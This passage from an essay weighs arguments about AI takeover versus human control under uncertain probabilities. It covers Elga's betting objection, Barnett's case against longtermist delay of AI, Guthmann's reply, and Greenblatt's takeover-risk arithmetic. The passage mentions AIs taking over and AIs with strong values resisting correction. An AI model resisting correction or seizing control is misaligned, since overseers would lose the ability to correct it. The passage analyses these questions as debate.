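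If you choose the option with the better worst case, you will prefer human control, because 5 is more than 0. If you choose the option with the better best case, you will prefer the AI, because 25 is more than 20. If you go by the midpoints, you will be neutral, because both are 12.5. If you reject an option only when it looks worse than the other on every probability in your range, you may choose either.

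This last rule is attractive because people can follow it without claiming knowledge that nobody has, but the philosopher Adam Elga raised a well-known objection to it. In his example, someone offers you two bets on a claim, one right after the other. On the first, you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. On the second, you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. But if your probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. The rule therefore allows you to turn both down and give up a certain $5, even if you learned nothing new between the bets and made no mistake about the facts.

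Defenders can answer that you should have considered the two bets together, since taking both is better than taking neither, whatever the probability. That reply works when you know about both bets in advance. People who want a good long-run future rarely know which choices they will face later, but they can look for combinations of projects in which each guards against the failure of the others. For example, a donor who can't tell whether people or AIs would do more good might fund both research on controlling AIs and research on giving them kinder aims.

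The objection also applies less directly to alignment than to the bets, because we have no second bet with which to hedge our decision about the future. Still, it shows that refusing to give odds has a downside and isn't necessarily more careful than guessing.

### Leaving the far future out

Another response is to base decisions on effects we can predict. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, compares AI with housing policy. Researchers have studied housing for decades and have plenty of data, but they still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years. Barnett concludes that nobody can credibly say what speeding up or slowing down AI would do over billions of years, so we shouldn't make living people sacrifice a great deal for such distant benefits.

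Setting the far future aside, he compares the lives a delay in AI would save with those it would lose. A one-year delay that reduced the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points seems clearly worthwhile to him. With eight billion people alive, it would save 800 million lives on average. He would not accept a ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one point. That would save 80 million lives on average, but nearly a billion people whom earlier AI might have saved would die of disease and old age. Alignment research that doesn't slow AI down would not cause such deaths.

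Charlie Guthmann replied to Barnett that we are more clueless about some questions than others. If you knew what a rainforest looked like but had never seen its animals, you couldn't say which species lived there, though you could guess that they ate and drank. Someone who visited the chimpanzees of five million years ago and knew that humans were coming might have predicted that humans would end up in charge and, with less confidence, that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

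Guthmann is right that some broad features of the future may be easier to predict than the details. But the chimpanzee example is about who would have power, not how good the result would be. Even now, people disagree about whether humans have raised the total well-being on Earth, because we have created both modern medicine and factory farms. Estimating the value of an AI civilisation is more like judging whether humans have raised well-being than predicting who would have power.

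Barnett does think some predictions about the distant future are possible. He accepts that deflecting a huge asteroid would make life from Earth more likely to spread through space. Guthmann pointed out that Bostrom's argument also requires those future lives to be good on the whole, which takes some foresight too. So distance in time can't be Barnett's only reason for refusing to compare human and AI futures. He also relies on his view that the two may be much alike, which is the point in dispute.

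He also raises the drift argument, asking anyone who wants to delay AI to show that the effect would last. In another exchange, a critic answered that certainty isn't necessary. If people are 99.9999999% likely to lose control eventually, they still have a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it, and a billionth of Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds is 10²⁹, far more than the number of people alive.

The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who relies on chances this small also has to count equally small chances of harm. There may be a one-in-a-billion chance that keeping people in control would make some terrible practice permanent. The critic needs a reason to think the good outcome is more likely than the bad one, and nobody can accurately compare probabilities that small. The case for alignment is much stronger if it rests on a 10% chance of a lasting effect, since people can at least look for evidence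 about that.

People who can't settle on a probability can also look for work that helps under all of them. Greenblatt thinks he may come to believe that giving AIs more sensible values does more good than preventing takeovers. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 25%, which is his estimate, and that unaligned AI scores 20 where human control scores 100. Raising the AI's score to 22 would gain 0.5 points on average, about as much as cutting the takeover risk by 0.6 percentage points. Raising it from 60 to 62 would gain the same 0.5 points, so the work doesn't depend on knowing how good unaligned AIs are. We would need to know whether it made takeovers more likely, perhaps because AIs with strong values of their own resisted correction. If unaligned AI started at 20, an increase in the risk of about 0.6 percentage points would cancel the gain.
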